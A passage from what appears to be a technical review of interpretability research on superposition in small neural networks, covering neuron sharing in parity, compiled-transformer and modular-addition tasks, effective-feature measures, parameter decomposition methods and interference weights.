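The square root makes the penalty act on whole neurons. Suppose one neuron does a job and the square root for that neuron is 1. Four identical neurons with all their weights halved would do the same job, because each would contribute a quarter as much to the output. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares, which gives 1 in both cases. The group lasso gives 1 for the single neuron and 4 × ½ = 2 for the four copies, so it pushes the network to concentrate a job in few neurons and shrink the others to zero.

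After this training, the connections were sparse. Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing skill A, and they couldn't recover skill B at any level of pruning.

However, the penalty didn't sort the two skills into separate sets of neurons. The additional training contained no examples of B, so nothing in that training rewarded keeping it, and the penalty removed whatever A didn't need. Training on both skills with the same penalty would show whether they separate into two groups of neurons. Training on A for the same length of time without the penalty would show how much of B disappears just because training no longer includes it.

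### No room or no reason to separate

Skills may become entangled because the network has too few neurons to separate them, or because nothing in the loss rewards separating them, which could happen even with plenty of neurons. Michaud and colleagues favour the second explanation for their parity networks, though they did not test it against the first.

A hand-built network gives an idea of how many neurons the two families need. Each of the six atomic parities takes three neurons, for a total of 18 in the first hidden layer. The control bits keep the answers of inactive subtasks at 0, so the second layer can count how many atomic answers are 1. Three neurons can compute the parity of that count, and both families can share them because no example activates both families. So 21 neurons are enough for the whole task.

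In this design, sharing neurons between skills causes interference in the first layer but not in the second, because the first layer reads random task bits, while the second reads answers that are zero unless the example tests that skill. A second-layer neuron that matters to both skills could therefore be a sign of an efficient solution. Pruning for skill A would still delete skill B, since B's nine first-layer neurons would be off on every example of A and would score zero. B survived in the trained networks, which suggests that the skills shared first-layer neurons too, although this design doesn't require that.

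The variation between random starts is also evidence that mixing isn't simply due to a shortage of neurons. Two networks of the same width have the same number of neurons, so a shortage that made mixing unavoidable should affect both. Earlier results support this. Newgas's network spread every AND over all its neurons even when it had enough for each AND to have its own, and Lecomte and colleagues showed that chance overlaps in the starting weights can become permanent.

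Separating tasks within a network can speed up learning, even when training doesn't produce the separation by itself. Liu and colleagues trained networks to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. In an ordinary network, the rare task almost always took at least twice as long to learn as the common one. When they split the network in advance into two unconnected halves, one for each number, most runs learned both tasks in about the same time. The ordinary network could have reached the same arrangement by setting the cross-connections to zero, but the loss depends only on how accurate the answers are, so training doesn't favor an arrangement for making learning faster.

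The evidence so far suggests that entanglement in the compositional networks comes from a lack of incentive to separate the skills rather than a lack of room. A direct test would keep the two families fixed and widen the network well beyond 21 neurons, with many random starts at each width. If lack of room is the cause, entanglement should fade as the network widens. If it persists, researchers will need a training method that rewards separation to make the skills easier to isolate.

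## Narrowing transformers that run known algorithms

The parity experiments left it unclear whether skills mix because a network lacks room. This is hard to test partly because nobody knows in advance which features a trained network will use. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing an algorithm as a program, converting the program into transformer weights and then narrowing the transformer.

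### From program to transformer

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that converts programs written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, into transformers. Some operations change the value at each position separately, which a layer of ReLU neurons can do. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

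Their main example computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

is_x = 1 if the letter is "x", otherwise 0
frac_prevs = the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. A number takes one dimension. A variable with a few possible values, such as the letter or the position, takes one dimension for each value, and only the dimension for the current value is 1. The example needs 14 dimensions, 12 for the inputs and one each for is_x and frac_prevs. Because no two variables share dimensions, the compiled model has no superposition and wastes a lot of space.

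### Squeezing 14 dimensions into six

Lindner and colleagues then replaced the wide residual stream with a narrow one. A single matrix W compressed what each layer wrote to the stream, and its transpose expanded the stream when a layer read from it. They froze all the other weights, so training could change only how the original features fit into the narrow space. The loss gave equal weight to the error in the final answer and the squared difference between the compressed and original models' outputs at each layer.

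The model worked essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14, but got worse below six. Comparing the features' directions in an eight-dimensional version showed where the savings came from. The letters "a", "b" and "c" had disappeared, since the program never needs to tell them apart. The input "x" and the two computed variables had mostly kept dimensions of their own. The indicators for position overlapped with one another, as did "x" and is_x, which carry almost the same information.

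Only the overlap among positions looks like superposition. Each letter has exactly one position, so two position indicators are never active at the same time and rarely interfere with each other. The rest of the reduction came from deleting unused features and merging duplicates, which any sensible compression would do.

### The same answers from a different code

Lindner and colleagues also compressed a program that sorts lists of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller. This count is the number's position in the sorted list, and an attention layer moves the number there. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 moves to position 2, counting from 0.

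The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The difference was traced to how the two models encoded the target position. The compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to use a single dimension whose value was the position.

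The compressed model apparently still counted and then moved, but it had replaced several yes-or-no features with one number. This happened even though the training loss penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. The number of features can therefore change even when the researchers wrote the program themselves, and a narrow network can save space by changing its features instead of sharing dimensions among them.

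*InterpBench* (2024), a set of transformers for testing interpretability methods, points out another limit of this kind of compression. The compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so any component that was entirely zero in the compiled model stays zero. A network trained from scratch would be unlikely to leave so many components unused.

### Counting effective features

Lindner and colleagues could inspect the overlaps because they knew the original features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of superposition for networks whose features are unknown. The measure uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

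Suppose the autoencoder has run on many inputs. Let sᵢ be dictionary entry i's share of the total activation, so that all the shares add up to 1. The entropy of the shares and the number of effective features are

H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ
F = e^H

If four entries have equal shares, H is ln 4 and F is 4. Unequal shares give a lower F. F divided by N, the number of neurons or dimensions in the layer, is the number of effective features per dimension. The table shows three cases for a layer with two neurons.

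| Shares of the four entries | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 3.13 | 1.57 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.80 | 0.90 |

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means superposition. The last row shows why this interpretation can't be taken literally. A linear readout needs four dimensions to recover four independently varying features exactly, even if three of them are rarely active. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't rule out sharing.

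To validate the measure, they trained 100 small networks that stored 20 features in five neurons. The ratio estimated through an autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. This shows that the measure ranks networks well, but not that the boundary between sharing and not sharing falls at exactly 1, because halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

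The count also depends on the autoencoder. When its sparsity penalty was weak, F kept growing with the dictionary because the autoencoder split single features into several, and when the penalty was very strong, features vanished. The method assumes that each feature is a single direction, but a number represented on a circle may need several dictionary entries to cover its two dimensions. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way.

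The ratio of effective features to dimensions can exceed 1. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, it was measured at more than 10.

### Reversal and sorting stop at one

Bereska and colleagues expected the ratio to rise through a range of values in compiled programs as they narrowed the residual stream. They used two programs, one that reverses sequences and one that sorts them, with sequences of at most five symbols drawn from a set of five. They compressed the programs as Lindner and colleagues had, but added a ReLU after each expansion, which can remove small amounts of negative interference.

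They found about 12 effective features for reversal and about 10 for sorting, both in compiled models and in transformers trained from scratch. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions, so its ratio of features to dimensions started at about 0.3. The ratio rose towards 1 as they removed dimensions. Features don't need to share dimensions for this part of the rise, because 12 features in 45 dimensions leave most of the space unused.

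The ratio then stopped rising. Removing more dimensions lowered F along with N, and performance worsened and finally collapsed. Sorting behaved the same way. Neither program clearly exceeded one effective feature per dimension.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features aren't sparse enough. A reversal program has to handle a symbol and a position every time it runs, so there is no guarantee that most of its variables will be inactive.

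This explanation is plausible for the variables but less so for the individual features. With five equally common symbols, each symbol's indicator is on only a fifth of the time, and no two are on at the same position. Two such indicators can share one dimension without error, as in the smallest storage example. This requires a ReLU, which Bereska and colleagues' compression includes. These indicators, at least, could therefore have shared dimensions in pairs, and the position indicators in Lindner and colleagues' example did overlap.

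The training setup may have prevented it. The loss gave matching the original layer outputs 100 times as much weight as matching the final answer, and the frozen layers were still built for the original code. Training also stopped as soon as the model reached perfect accuracy, which removed any further pressure toward a tidier arrangement. Transformers trained from scratch had similar feature counts without these restrictions, but that doesn't show how they would behave with too few dimensions.

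*InterpBench* gives a simpler reason. It leaves out a comparison involving superposition because models that perform a single task have "too few features" to show it. Five symbols and five positions make only ten indicators, close to both measured counts, although Bereska and colleagues don't identify the features they counted.

The measure could also miss some sharing of dimensions, because a few common features can keep F low while rarer ones overlap. The analysis also covered only the final layer. Bereska and colleagues say they took activations from compressed models with perfect accuracy, so a model that lost a little accuracy by sharing dimensions might be missing from the results. But the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the autoencoder, and it came at about the width where F met N, so the models did run out of room under this compression, whatever the exact number of features was.

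A larger vocabulary would test the sparsity explanation. With 100 equally common symbols instead of five, each indicator would be on only 1% of the time, while the program would stay the same. If the explanation is right, the ratio should rise above 1 before the model fails.

### Dropout on three parity tasks

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step, is another way to make neurons scarce. Bereska and colleagues applied it to networks with 16 to 128 neurons learning three parities of four bits each. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because a feature has to occupy several neurons to remain available when some are off. That finding might suggest that F should rise.

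Instead, F fell steadily, by up to half, as dropout increased, and it fell most in the narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues propose that the backup copies of each feature take up space that other features could have used. Neurons can therefore become more mixed while the layer represents fewer features.

Accuracy also fell, so some of the missing features may belong to parities that the network no longer computed. Four neurons can compute a four-bit parity, so 12 can compute all three. With 90% dropout, a 128-neuron network has about 13 neurons working at any moment, while a 16-neuron network has fewer than two, which is too few to do the task even if the parities share neurons.

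They also trained image classifiers on pictures altered to mislead the classifiers. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that this would reduce superposition. It reduced F in networks with eight hidden neurons but increased it in networks with 512. In both experiments, networks that were short of neurons represented less when training placed an extra demand on them.

### Fewer features after grokking

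Bereska and colleagues also measured F as a network with 48 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 53. F dropped sharply when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. F also correlated strongly (0.908) with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of a model's complexity. This was a single training run, and the autoencoder may split the circular features of modular addition, so the timing of the drop is more trustworthy than its size.

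The drop fits the idea that sparsity encourages sharing. A network that memorises has to recognise each of the roughly 1,120 training pairs, and each pair is a feature that is almost always off. The general solution replaces these features with a few waves that are active on every input. The number of neurons stayed the same throughout, so the fall in F must come from the change in features.

### How many frequencies survive

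A network doing modular addition places the numbers around a circle for each frequency it uses, and each circle takes two dimensions. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied the width of the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. The embedding represents each number before it reaches the neurons. Networks with wider embeddings kept more circles. Typically, three to five circles survived, usually those that the random starting weights had favoured.

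When Ding and colleagues left only one circle in a trained network, it could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Three circles need six dimensions, and even the narrowest embedding had 16, so the circles were never forced to overlap. As the embedding narrowed, the network kept fewer copies of the same basic algorithm.

Even a large modulus doesn't require many circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that if the neurons learn sine waves, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

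Other networks use far more frequencies than that. The 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 used all 11 available. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It proves that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, the solutions with the largest margin for a given overall weight size use every frequency and give each neuron just one. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. For addition modulo 97, the theorem needs at least 384 neurons, so it explains why neurons in wide networks each use one frequency, but it doesn't cover narrow networks.

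### A bottleneck that leads to memorising

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) narrowed a network much further in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*. They placed a linear bottleneck after the input layer of a ReLU network and trained the network on addition modulo 97, with three runs at each width.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Result within 50,000 steps | Median delay between memorising and generalising |
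|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | cannot fit the training data | – |
| 4 or 8 | memorises but does not generalise | – |
| 16 | generalises | 15,000 steps |
| 32 | generalises | 7,250 steps |
| 64 | generalises | 5,500 steps |
| 128 | generalises | 5,250 steps |

The known algorithm should fit in eight dimensions, although Kam and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of capacity. Eight dimensions have room for four circles, one more than Ding and colleagues found necessary. The delay before networks generalised grew as the bottleneck narrowed, so those with eight dimensions might have generalised with more training.

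Even one dimension is enough in principle. Let it hold the ordinary sum s = a + b. Three ReLU neurons can then wrap the sum around at 97:

g = ReLU(s) − 97 ReLU(s − 96) + 97 ReLU(s − 97)
score for answer c = 2cg − c²

If s is 100, g is 100 − 388 + 291 = 3. The score is highest when c equals g, so the network gives the right answer for every pair. If the network has no biases, a second dimension can supply the constants. This solution is readable, but it needs some very large weights, which weight decay discourages. So the networks with one or two dimensions failed because training did not find a solution that existed.

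Kam and colleagues did not examine the circuits inside the narrow networks. But at four and eight dimensions, accuracy on unseen pairs shows that the networks had not learned the general rule, so they did not contain the familiar algorithm.

### Fewer hidden neurons

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) tested how having fewer hidden neurons affects a hand-built version of the algorithm. In a 256-neuron ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97, the input weights of most neurons followed nearly square waves. Their frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48 possible values. In each periodic neuron, the phase of the output weights was the sum of the two input phases.

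Swaroop then built networks from this description, with a random phase for each neuron, and measured their accuracy at different widths. The table also includes results for neurons that square their input, with smooth waves instead of square waves.

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7% | 20% |
| 32 | 19% | 62% |
| 64 | 44% | 96% |
| 128 | 80% | almost 100% |
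| 256 | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 100% |

The decline is gradual because each neuron's signal is weak relative to its noise. By Swaroop's calculation, the signal from one ReLU neuron is about 0.3 times as large as its noise. Summing the outputs of N independent neurons multiplies this ratio by √N, which gives about 4.8 for 256 neurons and 1.2 for 16. The pairwise-AND circuit, in which every neuron served every output function, lost precision at the same rate. Each neuron here still has only one frequency, so a gradual loss of accuracy is not by itself a sign of superposition.

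*Interpreting modular addition in MLPs*, an online post, describes a similar construction that was over 95% accurate with 256 random neurons and perfect with 512. Its author suspected that networks with one hidden layer need a broad range of frequencies, but four were enough for the 24-neuron network that Pearce and colleagues trained, once training had spaced the phases evenly. Pearce and colleagues report that this network generalised only when they split at least one of its weight matrices into a product of two matrices.

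Trained networks can also be readable when their accuracy is low. Swaroop kept the width at 256 neurons and corrupted some of the training labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, the networks answered 0.4% of unseen pairs correctly, but their strongly periodic neurons still followed the phase rule. Swaroop extracted each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves, which raised the accuracy to 95.8%.

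### What narrowing does without sparsity

None of these modular-addition experiments found that a shortage of neurons made individual neurons combine several frequencies. However, they did not really test for this, because the frequencies are largely interchangeable. A network short of neurons can drop a frequency and still compute every answer, but less reliably. If it instead had to compute 100 separate functions, dropping one would make it get that function wrong.

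When features are always active, dropping one also gives a lower loss than making them share a dimension. In the smallest storage example, sharing gives twice the loss of dropping a feature if both features are always on. The waves in modular addition take varying values, so this ratio doesn't carry over exactly, but they are also active on every input and would interfere constantly if they shared a dimension.

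Narrowing alone has therefore produced very little superposition. The clearest case is the overlap among Lindner and colleagues' position indicators, which are the features in that program that are usually off and never on together. By contrast, in narrow networks with many sparse features, the features did share neurons or dimensions, as in the 100-function task with a fourth-power loss and Gibson's Bloom filter.

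The case that dense features are hard to put in superposition is strongest for modular addition, where the trained networks match the theory. It is weaker for reversal and sorting, because their individual features are sparse enough to share dimensions and their failure may be due more to the frozen layers. To separate the effect of density from that of the frozen layers, researchers would have to hold the width fixed and vary only how often each feature is active, which none of these studies did.

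## Whether analysis tools recover the mechanism

Researchers worked out most of the mechanisms described so far by inspecting the weights of very small networks. That isn't practical for a language model, so they are developing automatic methods that split a large network into simpler parts. Small networks with shared neurons are a good test for these methods because researchers already know at least part of the mechanism the methods should find.

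### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

A neuron can serve several features even when each of its weights serves only one. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has incoming weights (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x₂ is zero, removing (0, 1) doesn't change the neuron's output, so (1, 0) is enough to explain what the neuron does on that input.

Braun and colleagues built the 50-neuron network for attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that looks for such parts across a whole network. It splits the weights into components that must add up to the original weights, each as large as the full set. The network should need only a few components for any given input, and each component should be simple.

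At each training step, the method runs the original network on a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the outputs. It keeps only the highest-scoring components, up to a number the researcher sets in advance, and runs the network again with those alone. It then adjusts the components to bring the new outputs closer to the original network's. One penalty grows with the difference between the sum of all the components and the original weights. Another favours low-rank matrices. A rank-one matrix, the simplest case, responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction.

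Braun and colleagues started with 130 components for the 50-neuron network because some fall out of use during training. For each of the 100 inputs, they found a component that used the same neurons as the original network did for that input. They then removed half the components at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too.

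The match was imperfect because the components were somewhat too weak and some also carried part of a second input's function. Braun and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to the method using a fixed number of components per batch, which sometimes exceeded the number of active inputs.

### What the leak does to this result

The components seemed to recover 100 functions that 50 neurons were computing together. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the network's low loss to the mixing matrix, a leak between features through the residual connection. Their finding makes the components less informative, though not wrong.

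When an input is zero, the weights that carry it to the neurons have no effect, so removing them is harmless whatever the neurons compute. A network with sparse inputs can therefore be split into one component per input, as long as every input reaches the neurons. Finding 100 components rules out the naive solution, in which about half the inputs would have no component, but it did not reveal that the neurons were using a leak. Braun and colleagues had left the fixed embedding, where the leak arises, out of the decomposition.

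The network was also an easy case in one respect, because its 100 inputs lie along independent directions in 1,000 dimensions, so a component can read one input exactly and ignore the others. If a language model's residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions, components cannot isolate every feature this way, and removing the components for inactive features will always change the output a little.

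### Random removal instead of gradient estimates

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduces a successor that splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory than components the size of the network. The new method also tests directly whether the network can do without a piece, instead of estimating this from gradients.

For every piece and every input, a small auxiliary network predicts a number g between 0 and 1, called the causal importance. The method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, including to zero, one with g = 0.95 can shrink by at most 5%, and one with g = 1 does not change. Training keeps the network's output as close as possible to the original under these random changes, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A piece therefore keeps a high g only if shrinking it would change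 the output. The researcher no longer has to guess how many components each input needs.

The table compares the two methods on the same kinds of network. The first two rows give the length of the recovered weight vectors relative to the true ones, so 1 is ideal.

| Test | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forty features stored in ten dimensions | 0.94 | 1.01 |
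| Incoming weights of the 50-neuron network | one component per input | one piece per input |
| Readout of the 50-neuron network | about one component per input | 50 pieces that act as a single block |
| 102 functions spread over three layers | too sensitive to its settings | one group of pieces per input |

The results in the last row varied with the random start. The method also doesn't automatically join pieces from different layers into one mechanism. In these small networks, the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together.

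Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights prevents the method from splitting a step too finely. One test stored five features in two dimensions and then applied a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The stochastic method correctly found two pieces, one for each dimension. If the features form a regular pentagon, five full-strength pieces, one for each feature, would add up to 2.5 times the original matrix. Scaled down to give the right total, each piece would pass on only 40% of its feature.

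### An answer that was only partly known

The two methods disagree about the readout of the 50-neuron network. Before running the second method, its developers thought either answer could be right. They now prefer the single block because it reproduces the original computation more cleanly, and they blame the earlier result on a poorly chosen number of active components. So this part of the test had no independent answer to check against.

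The readout may not split because the method compares its result with the original network's output rather than with the correct answer. Suppose only feature i is active, and it leaks into output j through a shared neuron. A readout piece that serves only output j seems unnecessary, but removing it would also remove the leak, which the method counts as an error. Nearly every readout piece would then matter on nearly every input. When the researchers raised the penalty on causal importance, the readout did split into roughly one piece per feature, but the outputs no longer matched the original well.

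Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim propose their fourth-power network as a benchmark for both methods. It is a better test because they know its codewords and most of its readout. They plan to run the comparison themselves, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

In the plain version of that network, each codeword is visible as a column of the incoming weight matrix, so a decomposition method would add little. The version with a random 1,000-dimensional embedding hides the columns, so it would be a more informative test. The readout would be a harder test still. Researchers can calculate from the codewords how much each feature leaks into the others, so they could check whether a method separates the leaks from the useful signal. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested this separation against a known answer, although it is one of the reasons for decomposing weights.

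### Results from language models

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes a version of the decomposition that takes less compute. It explains the network's behavior only on chosen inputs and puts all other weights into a catch-all component. On the 50-neuron network, with three of the 100 inputs as targets, it found exactly three pieces of the incoming weights. It needed about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

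The same paper applies the method to a 12-layer language model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model completes the Python line "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The researchers picked two pieces specific to each line, paired them across the lines, and swapped the directions that the pieces in each pair write to. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on other text hardly changed.

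The success of these swaps is good evidence that the pieces do what the researchers think, because the training never optimised for it. But short memorised phrases are an easy case. An accurate edit also doesn't show that the decomposition found every part of the mechanism. If a network has two redundant ways to produce "np", the method may capture only one.

When the true mechanism is unknown, researchers can also check whether repeated runs agree. Two targeted runs on a smaller language model found very similar input directions. Full decompositions of the same model from different random starts agreed much less, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the best-matching pieces. Some disagreement is harmless, because a block that always acts as a whole can be split into pieces in many equivalent ways, but it is hard to tell how much.

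Those full decompositions come from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which extends the stochastic method by testing removals chosen to do the most damage. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says the model has 67 million parameters and reports editing its behaviour without further training. Shi and colleagues say the largest demonstrations so far are on models of about 100 million parameters.

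### Weights that the network would be better without

Sharing dimensions also makes the connections between features harder to read, even after the right features have been found. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe "interference weights", connections that exist only because features share dimensions. They ask readers to treat the claims in this informal note as preliminary.

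When a network copies five features through two dimensions, the task requires each feature to affect only its own output. But if the features form a pentagon of unit vectors, the effective weight from one feature to another is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Connection from feature 1 to | Weight the task needs | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| its own output | 1 | 1 |
| each of its two neighbours | 0 | 0.31 |
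| each of the two features further away | 0 | −0.81 |

Someone reading these weights as a circuit would conclude that feature 1 promotes two features and strongly suppresses two others, although none of these effects is part of the task. The output biases and ReLUs remove much of the interference but leave the misleading weights in place.

A weight's size is an unreliable guide to whether it can be ignored. Olah and colleagues trained a network to apply a more complicated set of connections to 128 features stored in 16 dimensions. The needed and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off separated them. Comparing networks can help tell them apart. When the researchers trained two networks from different random starts to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, the needed weights were clearly positive in both, while the unwanted weights in one network were unrelated to those in the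 other.

They also consider two stricter definitions. One subtracts the weights that a network with enough room would have, and the other removes each weight in turn to see whether the loss rises. Both are practical for toy networks but not for large ones, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. Using estimates that need less computation, such as how strongly a connection acts on typical inputs, they found most of the important weights in their toy network.

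Interference weights still affect what the network does, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. A description that leaves them out may be easier to read but miss some of the network's mistakes. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore these weights for many purposes, but aren't fully convinced.

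They also doubt that weights simply add up, as parameter decomposition assumes. Suppose two features share one dimension with opposite signs, and a later step must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas two components of 2 would add up to 4. Treating the shared weight as one component solves this case, but it works less naturally when features share a weight only partly.

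### An interference weight in a trained language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example outside a toy task. Its one-layer transformer can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet on the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Other paths outweigh it, and it has little effect on the final probabilities.

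This example doesn't depend on whether an analysis tool found the right features, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. For the hidden layer, they used a transcoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input using a large dictionary of features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions and features turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million effective weights.

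In one study, researchers scored each weight by how much it changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% that mattered least raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a training loss of roughly 3.3. But about 99 million weights remained, over 30 times the number of parameters in the model. Better filtering may not help much, since almost half of a random sample of weights improved the model's predictions on average. The researchers suspect that a better set of features is needed, and they expect the components from parameter decomposition to show similar interference.

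### A language model with known neurons

The known features of toy networks are usually independent and equally common, unlike those of language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer and a rule that keeps only the eight most active neurons at each position in the text.

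This rule made the neurons easier to interpret. Another language model described each of 100 sampled neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tested two common tools on one layer: a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's output from the output itself. Both had 8,192 dictionary entries and could use eight at a time, exactly matching the layer. An ideal tool would recover the direction each neuron writes to.

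| Tool | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the closest true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.47 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.71 |

The best match among 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so both tools did better than chance. But the autoencoder reconstructed the output quite accurately with mostly wrong directions, even though the layer perfectly met the autoencoder's assumptions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a tool has found the features a network uses. Counts of effective features rely on the same kind of autoencoder, though a count could be roughly right even when the directions are wrong.

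### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

To study sharing, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, with no limit on how many of the dense layer's neurons could be active. The dense layer reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, where 0 is a perfect match.

About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the student's average activity on the inputs that activated a given teacher neuron. Conversely, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's activity. One student neuron, for example, combined words for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", time expressions after "upon", and the words "again" and "in" after "together".

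The figure of 20 is more informative because it means each teacher neuron relies mainly on about 2% of the student's neurons. The figure of 150 largely follows from it. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is used by 160 teacher neurons on average.

Both figures are approximate, since up to eight teacher neurons are active at once and the method credits the student's activity to all of them. The same problem affects the finding that teacher neurons which are often active together use more similar sets of student neurons. Some of that similarity is automatic, because their averages come partly from the same inputs.

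The weights provide more direct evidence. Korznikov and colleagues predicted each student neuron's weights by averaging the weights of its teacher neurons in proportion to their contributions. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. A student neuron is therefore partly a blend of teacher neurons, but the prediction accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of its weight vector. The rest is still unexplained, and nobody has rebuilt the student from this description.

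Sharing emerged here under squared error, although the same loss led to the naive solution when 50 neurons had to produce 100 independent outputs. The student has to produce only 256 numbers, so its 1,024 neurons can reach every possible output without keeping the teacher's 8,192 functions distinguishable. The experiment shows that neurons become mixed when a layer learned from natural language has to fit into fewer neurons. To show computation in superposition, researchers would also need to recover the individual teacher neurons' values from the student. Korznikov and colleagues report only the student's average error, which could hide rare teacher neurons that the student ignores.

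They also note that such a small model, trained only on children's stories, can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The student learned from a finished sparse layer, whereas an ordinary language model simultaneously learns its features and how they share neurons.

The teacher and student layers have similar inputs and outputs but very different neurons. A transcoder is trained only on a layer's inputs and outputs, so it would probably learn much the same dictionary from either layer and couldn't show in which one features share neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a similar concern about replacement models, whose internal structure may differ from the original model's. Parameter decomposition works on the weights, so it could in principle distinguish the two layers. Running it on the student and comparing the pieces with the teacher's neurons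 would test the method on features that came from text.
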